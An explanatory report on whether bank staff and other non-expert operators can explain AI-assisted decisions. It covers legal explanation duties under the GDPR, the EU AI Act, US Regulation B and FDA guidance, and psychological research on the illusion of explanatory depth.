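# Can ordinary operators explain the AI outputs they are held accountable for?

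## Who has to explain an AI output, and what would count as explaining it?

An explanation duty is a legal, contractual or professional requirement to explain the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a decision that someone made with its help. Lenders use AI systems to estimate whether an applicant will repay, doctors use them to suggest diagnoses, and judges in some countries use them when deciding whether to grant bail. These users usually did not build the systems, and few know how the systems work, but they may still have to explain a decision to a loan applicant, a patient or a defendant.

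A person with a duty to explain an AI output may be unable to do so, and may not realize it, because people tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Psychologists call this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth.

### A refused loan

A loan officer at a bank types an applicant's details into a computer, and the words "high risk" appear on the screen. The officer refuses the loan and must then write to the applicant to say why.

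Something close to this happened to a customer of the British bank HSBC in April 2025. According to *DRN-5705998*, a case file from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against UK financial firms, a Mr J applied for a £20,000 personal loan. HSBC declined and told him the reason was his credit score. He obtained his credit report, and the credit reference agency told him it had no record of anything that would explain the rejection. When he complained, the bank replied that it had assessed his application using credit scoring. Credit scoring need not involve AI, but Mr J would have had the same difficulty either way, because he could not act on the reason he was given.

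Real lending also involves more than one officer and one screen. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of them employees of lenders. Bank software there shows front-desk staff a traffic light. Green means they should generally approve the loan, red means they should reject it, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software. The software followed rules set by managers and involved no machine learning, yet staff who worked closely with it called it AI and often did not know whether they were using AI or a rule-based system. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by HIIG, the Berlin institute that ran the study, adds that front-desk staff have no authority to decide clear cases and that adaptive AI is not yet widespread in these credit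 checks. A loan officer with a machine-learning model on the screen is therefore somewhat ahead of ordinary German practice, but the officer's ignorance of the system is realistic.

### The system and the people around it

Here, a model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as an applicant's income, debts and payment history, into an output. The output can be a prediction, a recommendation, a piece of text or, for the loan officer, a label. In machine learning, developers use a training procedure to fit the model to past cases, such as earlier loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, instead of writing its rules by hand.

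Many such models are black boxes. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but who have difficulty understanding how it gets from one to the other. The model may be too complex, or its owner may keep it secret. The paper's own loan model, for example, was complex even though it used only seven facts about each applicant. It consisted of 100 decision trees, each a short series of questions ending in a verdict, and its output was the majority verdict. Anyone can follow one tree, but following all 100 at once is not feasible. Secrecy has the same effect on an operator as complexity, so even the simple rules behind a German traffic light can be a black box to a member of staff who has never seen them.

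Whether a system counts as understandable depends on who is trying to understand it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, therefore sorted people and organisations by what they do with a machine learning system:

- creators build or own it;
- operators give it inputs and receive its outputs;
- executors make decisions that the outputs inform;
- decision-subjects live with those decisions;
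- data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into its training;
- examiners audit or investigate it.

One person can hold several roles. A doctor who consults a diagnostic system both operates it and helps decide on the treatment. But for a loan application, Tomsett and colleagues classed the lender's customer-facing employees as operators and its senior employees as executors. The senior employees determine how outputs become decisions, while the employee who meets the applicant "simply communicates the decision". The person who writes the letter to the applicant may therefore have neither built the model nor made the decision.

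Lawmakers instead assign roles by organisation. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The bank is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it built its own scoring system.

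From here on, an operator is a person who uses a model's output in their work but did not build the model and has no training in machine learning. The loan officer is an operator, whether they make the decision or only pass it on. (The Act defines the word much more broadly, to include providers, deployers, importers and distributors.) The affected person, here the applicant, is the subject of a decision that someone makes with the help of an output. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticizes role-based schemes for conflating what people do with what they know, giving the example of auditors, who might want the same fine detail as a model's builders without having their expertise. The criticism is fair, so the definition of an operator specifies a lack of training, because an engineer in the same job would face a different problem.

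### Three things that go by the name of explanation

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) define an explanation as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker took certain inputs and reached a certain conclusion. They say it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. They note that a bank may properly treat income as decisive, but an applicant could object if the bank gave income different weight in apparently similar cases.

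All three questions are about what produced the result. People who ask for an explanation often want something else too, and the loan letter shows how different the possible answers are.

| Kind of explanation | Question | What the loan officer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism explanation | What in the model caused this output? | "Two missed payments last year did most to produce the high-risk label." |
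| Grounds for reliance | Why was it right or wrong to act on the output? | "Most past borrowers with this label fell behind, and I found nothing in your file that sets your case apart." |
| Role of the output | What part did the output play in the decision? | "I refused because of the label. Bank policy does not let me overrule it." |

An officer could truthfully write any one of these sentences without being able to write the other two. An officer who knows that missed payments drove the label may not know how often the label is wrong. One who has seen the label's track record may not know what produced it in this case. The officer who had no choice can fully describe the role of the output while knowing nothing about the model or its record. HSBC's reply to Mr J was closest to the last of these.

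Mechanism explanations raise a further problem because, as Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, infinitely many explanations can fit a single decision, though only one matches the process that led to it. They distinguish explanations that draw on that process from rationalisations that a person or another program constructs afterwards from the outside, and they warn that the end user may be unable to tell them apart. The sentence about missed payments could be a rationalisation that the officer copied in good faith from the screen.

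Scholars disagree about how much justifying a decision depends on knowing what caused it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how it was reached. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats an explanation as one part of a justification. That view fits a judge, who both weighs the reasons and gives the ruling, better than it fits the loan officer. People can sensibly rely on thermometers without knowing how they work, as long as someone has checked the readings.

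The role of the output looks the easiest to explain, since it concerns the officer's own work and requires no computer science. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook, advises organisations whose decisions have meaningful human involvement to explain how and why a person reached a judgement with the help of an AI output. The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* gives some affected people a right to learn the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues remark that people are poor at reconstructing their own reasons after the event, so an officer may sincerely write that the label was one factor among several when it actually decided the case.

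### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single output, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a rejected loan application as their example of a local explanation. They expect global explanations to matter more to someone looking for bias across many cases.

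A general account of how a model works cannot replace an explanation of an individual decision, or vice versa. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* compared a credit model with a constrained version of it. Across all applicants, the main factors stayed largely the same, including the loan term, the size of the instalments, income and an existing credit score. But individual predictions moved towards the average, so high-risk applicants received lower risk scores and low-risk applicants received higher ones. A loan officer relying on the list of main factors would have given the same general account of both versions, which would not have explained why a particular applicant's score changed. Similarly, if a letter to one applicant cites two missed payments, that gives the officer little help in explaining the result for the next applicant, who has missed none and may still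 be rated high risk.

### Four tests

It is hard to tell from an explanation's wording whether the person giving it understands anything. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts an approach based on abilities, which are easier to check: a person understands something if and only if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding it. Four abilities matter for the loan letter: three of the officer's and one of the applicant's.

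The prediction test measures whether the explainer can predict the model's output for a new case. In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must name the model's output, whether or not it is correct. The loan officer could try this by covering the screen and guessing the label for the next file. Researchers often use the test as a proxy for overall understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used it this way, with 20 trials per participant, but also describes prediction as only one of several abilities.

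In the change test, the explainer has to name a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. For example, they might say that the applicant would have passed if they had asked for £15,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this counterfactual simulation. The term has since changed meaning. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), it means predicting the output after someone else has changed the input, which is closer to the prediction test.

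The error test is whether the explainer can spot a wrong output. This may require no knowledge of the model. An adviser at a German bank told Züger and colleagues about a customer who had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the severance pay would easily cover the gap, but the software counted him as having no income. The adviser spotted the mistake because they knew the customer's circumstances.

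To pass the challenge test, the letter must give the applicant something to contest. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation should enable consumers to recognise a violation of their rights and react. "Your credit score was too low" fails the test, but "Our records show two missed payments last year" passes because the applicant can produce bank statements. Lenders have a motive to explain less than this. Tomsett and colleagues observe that an applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system will game it.

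People who do better on one test of understanding may do worse on another. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a study in which 8,860 adults imagined they were loan applicants and judged whether five credit decisions were correct. One group saw only an overview of the data available to the algorithm. Another saw which factors counted, their weights, and the exact decision rule. The people with the rule were much better at naming the most important factor (85% against 67%) and somewhat more likely to feel confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% against 72%), but they judged fewer of the decisions correctly (75% against 82%). In one case, the algorithm had refused an applicant without considering an income of £280,000. Of those who saw only the overview, 51% challenged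 the refusal, compared with 31% of those who had the rule.

The researchers suggest that people who can see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule was sound. The participants were members of the public judging a deliberately simple algorithm, so the percentages may not apply to experienced loan officers. They still show that knowing how a model works and catching its mistakes are separate abilities, and that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can catch mistakes.

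### Answering for the decision

The letter matters to the officer as well as the applicant, because somebody may hold the officer to account for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Publishing a description of the scoring model would make the bank more transparent, but would not by itself hold anyone to account.

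The applicant can question the loan officer but has little power to impose consequences. A manager can discipline the officer, and a court or regulator can act against the bank. Züger and colleagues report a worry, common in the literature, that organisations put people into automated processes to have somebody to blame. They argue that these people should not be liable for outcomes they cannot influence.

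Under Bovens's definition, the actor explains their own conduct. The officer relied on the label and refused the loan, so the officer would naturally explain the grounds for relying on the label and the role of the output in the decision. A mechanism explanation describes the workings of the model, which the officer neither designed nor controls. Yet a letter that leaves out the cause of the label may give the applicant nothing to contest. Whether a duty to explain is reasonable therefore depends on which of the three kinds of explanation a person without training in machine learning can give, and which of the four tests that explanation would pass.

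## What do laws and professional rules ask of operators?

Most rules on explaining AI outputs place the duty on an organisation, such as a bank, a credit-scoring company or a software maker, but they differ in what it must explain. European data protection law requires an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision, the EU AI Act requires an account of the part the AI system played, and US lending law requires the main reasons for a refusal. In practice an employee often has to put the explanation into words, so it matters how much that employee must understand to give the explanation each rule requires.

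### The logic behind an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right to find out how organisations use their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes about them on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must provide this information.

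In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what counts as meaningful information in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of a negative automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least to explain properly why it could not. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the CJEU what the firm must do in practice.

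The CJEU ruled that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce her credit profile. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. An algorithm or other complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because a layperson could not follow them. The Court suggested that the firm could tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against hers.

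This requires a mechanism explanation, and the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story made up afterwards. The suggestion about different data resembles the change test. To meet the duty, somebody has to know how the system reached its result and be able to explain it simply. A loan officer who sees only a label cannot know how the system reached it. Dun & Bradstreet at least had access to its own scoring system, while the phone company's staff had only the rating.

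A lender that buys credit scores from an agency may still have to explain them. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) quotes guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which a lender that relies on a score to reject an applicant "must be able to explain it and the rationale". Under the guidelines, the lender should also tell applicants that it regularly tests its scoring methods to keep them fair, effective and unbiased. Telling applicants about the tests helps to show grounds for relying on the score, and a loan officer could do this without knowing how the model works.

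The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So a bank cannot avoid the duty just by having an officer click "confirm". But if the officer really weighs the label against other evidence, the GDPR may give the applicant no right to an explanation of it.

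### What lawyers made of real explanations

The guidelines do not define an adequate explanation, so State and colleagues showed typical explanations to legal experts. They contacted about thirty GDPR experts, and nine completed a questionnaire. They also held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts played the in-house legal consultant of a bank whose model had refused a customer. The researchers trained the model, a random forest (decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote), on credit records from southern Germany. It classified about 81.5% of test cases correctly.

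Every expert saw basic information about the model and a chart of the factors that mattered most across all applicants. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal:

- SHAP, a feature attribution method, gave each input a share of the credit for the output and displayed the shares in charts;
- DICE, a counterfactual explanation, listed changes to the customer's details that would have led to approval;
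- LORE stated a rule that the refusal followed, together with a rule that would have led to approval.

Most of the experts found that the explanations did not help them understand the decision or assess whether it was lawful. The chart for all applicants did worst. One expert wrote that they would need extra training to interpret it, and another could not see how to use it to argue that a customer was creditworthy. An expert who saw the SHAP charts for the individual customer called them "too difficult for me". Opinions of LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible", although only four experts saw it.

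DICE did somewhat better. A small majority of the experts thought it would help a customer contest the decision, since it shows which details to check and what to improve. But they generally considered it inadequate for finding out whether the decision was fair and lawful. For example, a customer could learn that the bank would have approved a smaller loan and still not know whether it had discriminated.

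People may also need less understanding to contest a decision than the law's wording implies. One expert said that customers could use the individual SHAP charts to contest a refusal even without understanding them, because they would know where to inquire further. An explanation could therefore pass the challenge test even if its reader would fail the prediction test.

Each expert assessed one correct refusal and one mistaken refusal, and wanted much the same information in both cases. Several asked for plain text alongside the charts. In the interviews, two experts argued strongly for including a justification of the decision as well as an account of how the model reached it.

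The study had nine respondents and used an imaginary bank, so it cannot establish how lawyers in general would react, and a bank could have presented the same information more clearly. But the experts' task was close to the one an operator faces. They received the output of an explanation tool and had to judge whether it would be an adequate answer to a customer. They struggled even though they knew the law much better than a typical loan officer would and some had read research on such tools.

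### The part the AI system played

The EU AI Act fills part of the gap that the GDPR leaves when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 requires deployers to explain decisions they make about people on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. A person is owed an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR remains the main source of this right for fully automated decisions.

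The bank must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An officer can usually describe the role, but it is less clear what counts as a "main element". The term might cover only the officer's own reasons, or it might also cover whatever led the system to assign its label. A recital, one of the introductory notes that help courts interpret the EU AI Act, suggests the broader meaning, since it states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

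The same recital may narrow the right, because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, a word that Article 86 does not contain. A bank could therefore argue that the applicant has no right to an explanation because its officer treated the label as one factor among several. The outcome might then depend on the officer's own account of how much the label mattered, which could be mistaken.

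It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

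The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Article 86, so formally the article already applies.

Article 86 may have little to apply to, however, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, Article 6, has been postponed. On one reading, no such system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can yet claim an explanation. On another, a system only has to appear in Annex III, since the lawmakers chose to leave Article 86 alone when they moved the other dates. Only a court can settle the matter, but the first reading fits the wording better, because Article 6 also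 exempts some of the listed systems, and without it nobody can say which ones count.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to providers and deployers of a high-risk system from before the new date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that new copies of an older system can also be exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Read literally, this could mean that a bank that keeps its present scoring model never owes an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

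A bank that assumes it is exempt still takes a risk. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the Act and advises companies to make sure their compliance documents would stand up to such claims.

### How much staff should understand

Article 13 of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its outputs.

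Article 14, on human oversight, requires the system to reach the deployer in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it when necessary. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

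These articles come closest to setting a legal standard for what an operator must understand, and the standard is mostly practical. A loan officer would have to know what "high risk" means, how accurate the label is and when not to trust it, all of which the provider can explain in a manual. The officer would not have to trace how the model combined income and payment history. However, the drafters assume that staff with good instructions and training will be able to oversee the system, and there is evidence that human overseers often miss a system's mistakes.

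All three articles are in the postponed chapter, so they will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. If Article 86 already applies, a bank may owe applicants an explanation more than a year before its provider has to supply the instructions that would help staff write it.

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, is the Act's main rule on what staff should know. It has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all kinds of AI systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows how a 2026 amendment changed its wording. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the article explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

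According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had wanted to remove the obligation on companies altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form. The amending regulation cites the burden on smaller firms as the reason for the change. A&O Shearman describe the result as an "obligation of means", which requires the organisation to make an effort but not to achieve a given outcome. In practice, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, this means keeping records of training rather than certifying each person's competence. A bank could hold a course on AI, record who attended and comply with Article 4 even if the loan officer could not explain any of the labels afterwards.

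### Specific reasons in US lending

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before machine learning became common in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Regulation B expressly prohibits lenders from answering that the applicant did not meet their internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. HSBC told Mr J that the reason was his credit score, which would not have been enough under these rules.

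The official commentary on Regulation B limits how much a lender must explain. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Number of recent inquiries on your credit report" can therefore be a valid reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

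In one method described in the commentary, a lender using a scoring system compares the refused applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, then reports the largest shortfalls as the reasons. If those applicants averaged 40 points for payment history and 25 for income, and the refused applicant received 15 and 22, the shortfalls are 25 and 3, so payment history comes first.

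A lender can readily give reasons for a credit decision made with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for factors such as payment history and income. A random forest doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs another method, such as SHAP, to estimate how much each one mattered. If that estimate is wrong, the reasons in the lender's letter may be wrong too, and the officer who signs the letter will rarely be able to check the estimate.

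The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on complex algorithms. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse vague or missing reasons by claiming that its model is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders should not choose the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The circulars explain how the bureau interpreted the law at the time and create no duties of their own. The requirement to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

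US law therefore requires a short mechanism explanation and presumes that someone at the lender, though not necessarily the person who sends the letter, can identify the factors that mattered. Many lenders could meet this duty with software that inserts the reasons automatically.

### Software that a doctor can check

For some medical software, US law gives the maker the job of explaining the software to its users. Software that advises doctors can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software on several conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

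The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but it could not drop this condition, which is in the statute. The guidance recommends that developers meet the condition by describing in plain language what information the software uses, how it arrives at its recommendations and how well it performed in their tests. It also recommends pointing out missing or unusual patient data.

This rule relies more on the operator's ability than the lending rules do, since a doctor has to be able to review a recommendation and disagree with it. But doctors have medical knowledge, so they can sometimes recognise a bad recommendation from the facts alone, as the German bank adviser could in the severance case.

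The condition does not give doctors a general right to software they can understand. Products that fail it can still reach hospitals as medical devices under FDA rules. Software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption however well its outputs are explained. In those cases the law relies mainly on regulating the product, and a doctor may lawfully use an output whose basis they cannot review.

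### The organisation's duty and the employee's letter

Under each of these rules, an organisation normally has to give the explanation. The last column of the table shows what someone in that organisation must know to do so.

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | To whom | What somebody there must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Affected person | How that person's data led to the result |
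| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | What part the output played, and the main elements of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret outputs, and the system's accuracy and limits |
| Regulation B | Lender | Applicant | Which factors counted most against the applicant |
| Cures Act exemption | Software maker | Health professional | The basis for each recommendation |

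An organisation can divide this knowledge among its staff. In a large bank, data scientists might identify the factors behind a label, lawyers might approve the wording and the loan officer might send the letter. The bank would then have met its duty even if the officer understood little of the letter.

The arrangement works less well when the applicant replies. The GDPR gives people subject to fully automated decisions the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Data protection authorities' guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and ability to change the decision, but the front-desk staff Züger and colleagues describe had no authority over clear refusals. Such an employee could read the reasons aloud and pass the complaint on, but could not defend or reverse the decision.

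Some professionals have their own duty to understand the AI tools they use. The American Bar Association advises in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of the particular tool's capabilities and limitations, though they need not become experts in the technology. Lawyers also remain responsible for what they file and cannot pass that responsibility to the company that made the tool. Courts have sanctioned lawyers whose filings cited cases that an AI system had invented.

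A loan officer usually has no comparable professional code, but the employer can assign a similar responsibility through a job description or internal policy. None of the lending rules described here requires the bank to check first whether the officer could explain the label without the prepared text.

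## Why do people think they understand things they cannot explain?

If a bank asks its loan officers whether they understand the scoring system, their answers might be sincere but wrong. People say they understand how a zipper or a flush toilet works, then try to explain it and find that they can't. Psychologists have studied this "illusion of explanatory depth" for more than twenty years, mostly with household devices, and still disagree about its causes and what their experiments measure.

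### Rate, explain, rate again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described the illusion in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate their understanding of something several times, with a task before most of the later ratings. Such ratings measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand a thing. Tested understanding is how well they can explain it or predict what it will do.

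*Understanding, fast and shallow* and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7, with sample explanations that show what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 items, such as how a zipper or a can opener works.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rate their understanding of those items again.
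4. They answer a diagnostic question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, and rate themselves again. For a hand-operated air pump, the question might be how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber.
5. They read a short expert explanation and, in its light, rate how well they had understood the item before reading it.
6. They rate how well they understand the item now.

The last rating helps check whether people simply lower their ratings every time they are asked. If they did, their ratings would not rise after they read the expert's account.

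In the third step, participants had to explain the items by saying how each step caused the next, and write "GAP" wherever they could not connect two steps, according to *Illusions of Explanatory Depth (IOED)*, a blog post that reprints the instructions. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. A lack of schooling is an unlikely explanation, since according to the post they were graduate students at Yale.

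Later experiments measured the size of the drop. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, cites an earlier study at Lehigh University in which 51 participants explained five devices. Ratings fell significantly for four of them, with effect sizes from 0.37 for a can opener to 0.83 for a car's ignition system. An effect size of this kind compares a difference with the normal spread of the ratings, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Wilson's own first experiment, the average rating across twelve devices started near the middle of the seven-point scale, at 4.12, and fell to 3.40.

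A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding does not directly show how much they know, because both ratings are self-assessments. Their written explanations are better evidence. When researchers ask how a cylinder lock, a toilet or a bicycle works, people may name only one or two correct components and may connect even those wrongly (Keil, 2010, *The Feasibility of Folk Science*).

### Capital cities, recipes and film plots

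People overrate themselves in many ways, so Rozenblit and Keil also ran this kind of test on facts such as the capitals of countries, procedures such as how to cook pasta, and the plots of films. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the drop in self-ratings was much smaller for facts and stories, and absent for procedures. Someone who claims to know how to cook pasta can usually describe how, and claims just as much knowledge afterwards.

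Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion goes beyond general overconfidence. People seem to be especially bad at judging their knowledge of causes. A loan officer's claim to know how to process an application would therefore be more trustworthy than a claim to know how the system reaches its result, even if the officer felt equally sure of both.

The illusion is less neatly limited to mechanisms than the first experiments implied. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) note in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that other researchers have since found it where there is little or no mechanism to explain, such as when people explain how to administer a flat tax.

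### Where the false confidence may come from

Rozenblit and Keil proposed several causes. One is that people confuse what they can see with what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel and work out the rest on the spot. Away from the bicycle, they still feel that they remember the whole thing, although much of the detail was never in their memory. Visible parts may also distract people from the hidden ones.

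People also mistake knowledge at one level for knowledge at a deeper one. A person may know that a toilet has a tank, a float and a valve, and that pressing the handle empties the tank, without knowing what makes the water stop. Knowing the names of the parts and what the toilet is for feels like understanding the mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people answer an easier question in place of a hard one, and that ordinary English encourages this. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

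Explanations also have no clear end point. People trying to recall the capital of Peru either produce a name or do not, and a film's plot ends with the film. An explanation of a car's ignition can always go one level deeper, to the chemistry of the battery and beyond, so people have no obvious sign that theirs is too short. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) makes the same point about science, where completely understanding a phenomenon would require knowing every variable and condition in the system.

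People are more likely to overestimate their understanding of things they have had little practice explaining. Most adults have told somebody the plot of a film or explained a recipe, and found out whether the listener could follow. They have rarely had to explain how a lock works, from start to finish, to anyone who would notice a missing step.

Another proposal is that people mistake access to knowledge for having it themselves. Rabb, Fernbach and Sloman (2019) argue that individuals live in a "community of knowledge" and have trouble telling what they know from what others know. Wilson gives the example that almost everybody knows humans need oxygen, but few can say why. Wilson also describes an experiment by Sloman and Rabb (2016) that used made-up phenomena, so participants could not have known anything about them. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that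 scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to access. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to obtain. If the proposal is right, a loan officer could feel more knowledgeable about a scoring model merely because the bank has a data science team nearby.

Wanting to know something may have a similar effect. Meyers and colleagues cite Gaviria and Corredor's finding that people overestimated their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, apparently because they thought it more respectable to understand inflation. Rozenblit and Keil doubted that social desirability mattered much. But if it does, telling employees they are expected to understand a system could raise their confidence without teaching them anything.

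Expertise does not reliably prevent this overconfidence either. *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) found that well-educated people judged their ability to explain everyday topics fairly accurately, but overrated their ability to explain topics from the subject they had studied at university. Fisher and Keil suggested that people do not notice how much of their coursework they have forgotten. An officer with a degree in finance might therefore be more overconfident about credit risk than a colleague who never studied it.

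Several of these causes may operate at once, and researchers have not isolated any of them well enough to say how much of the illusion it accounts for.

### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

The usual account of the experiments is that people who write an explanation reach a step they cannot explain, realise that they understand less than they thought, and lower their rating. If that were the only cause, explaining a zipper should change how well people think they understand zippers, but not how well they think they understand snow.

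Meyers and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for all six devices, including the five they had not explained. The similarity of the devices made no detectable difference.

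The second experiment, with 327 people, added a comparison group who copied out a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. The instructions now defined understanding, for everyone, as being able to give the chain of causes. Ratings fell in all groups, but by about twice as much among people who had explained something.

In the third experiment, 264 people considered two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (trade with China and legal immigration). Explaining one item again lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the others, even unrelated ones. Those who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards, but lowered their ratings of everything else. The same thing happened with snow. Noticing a gap in an explanation seems unlikely to produce that pattern.

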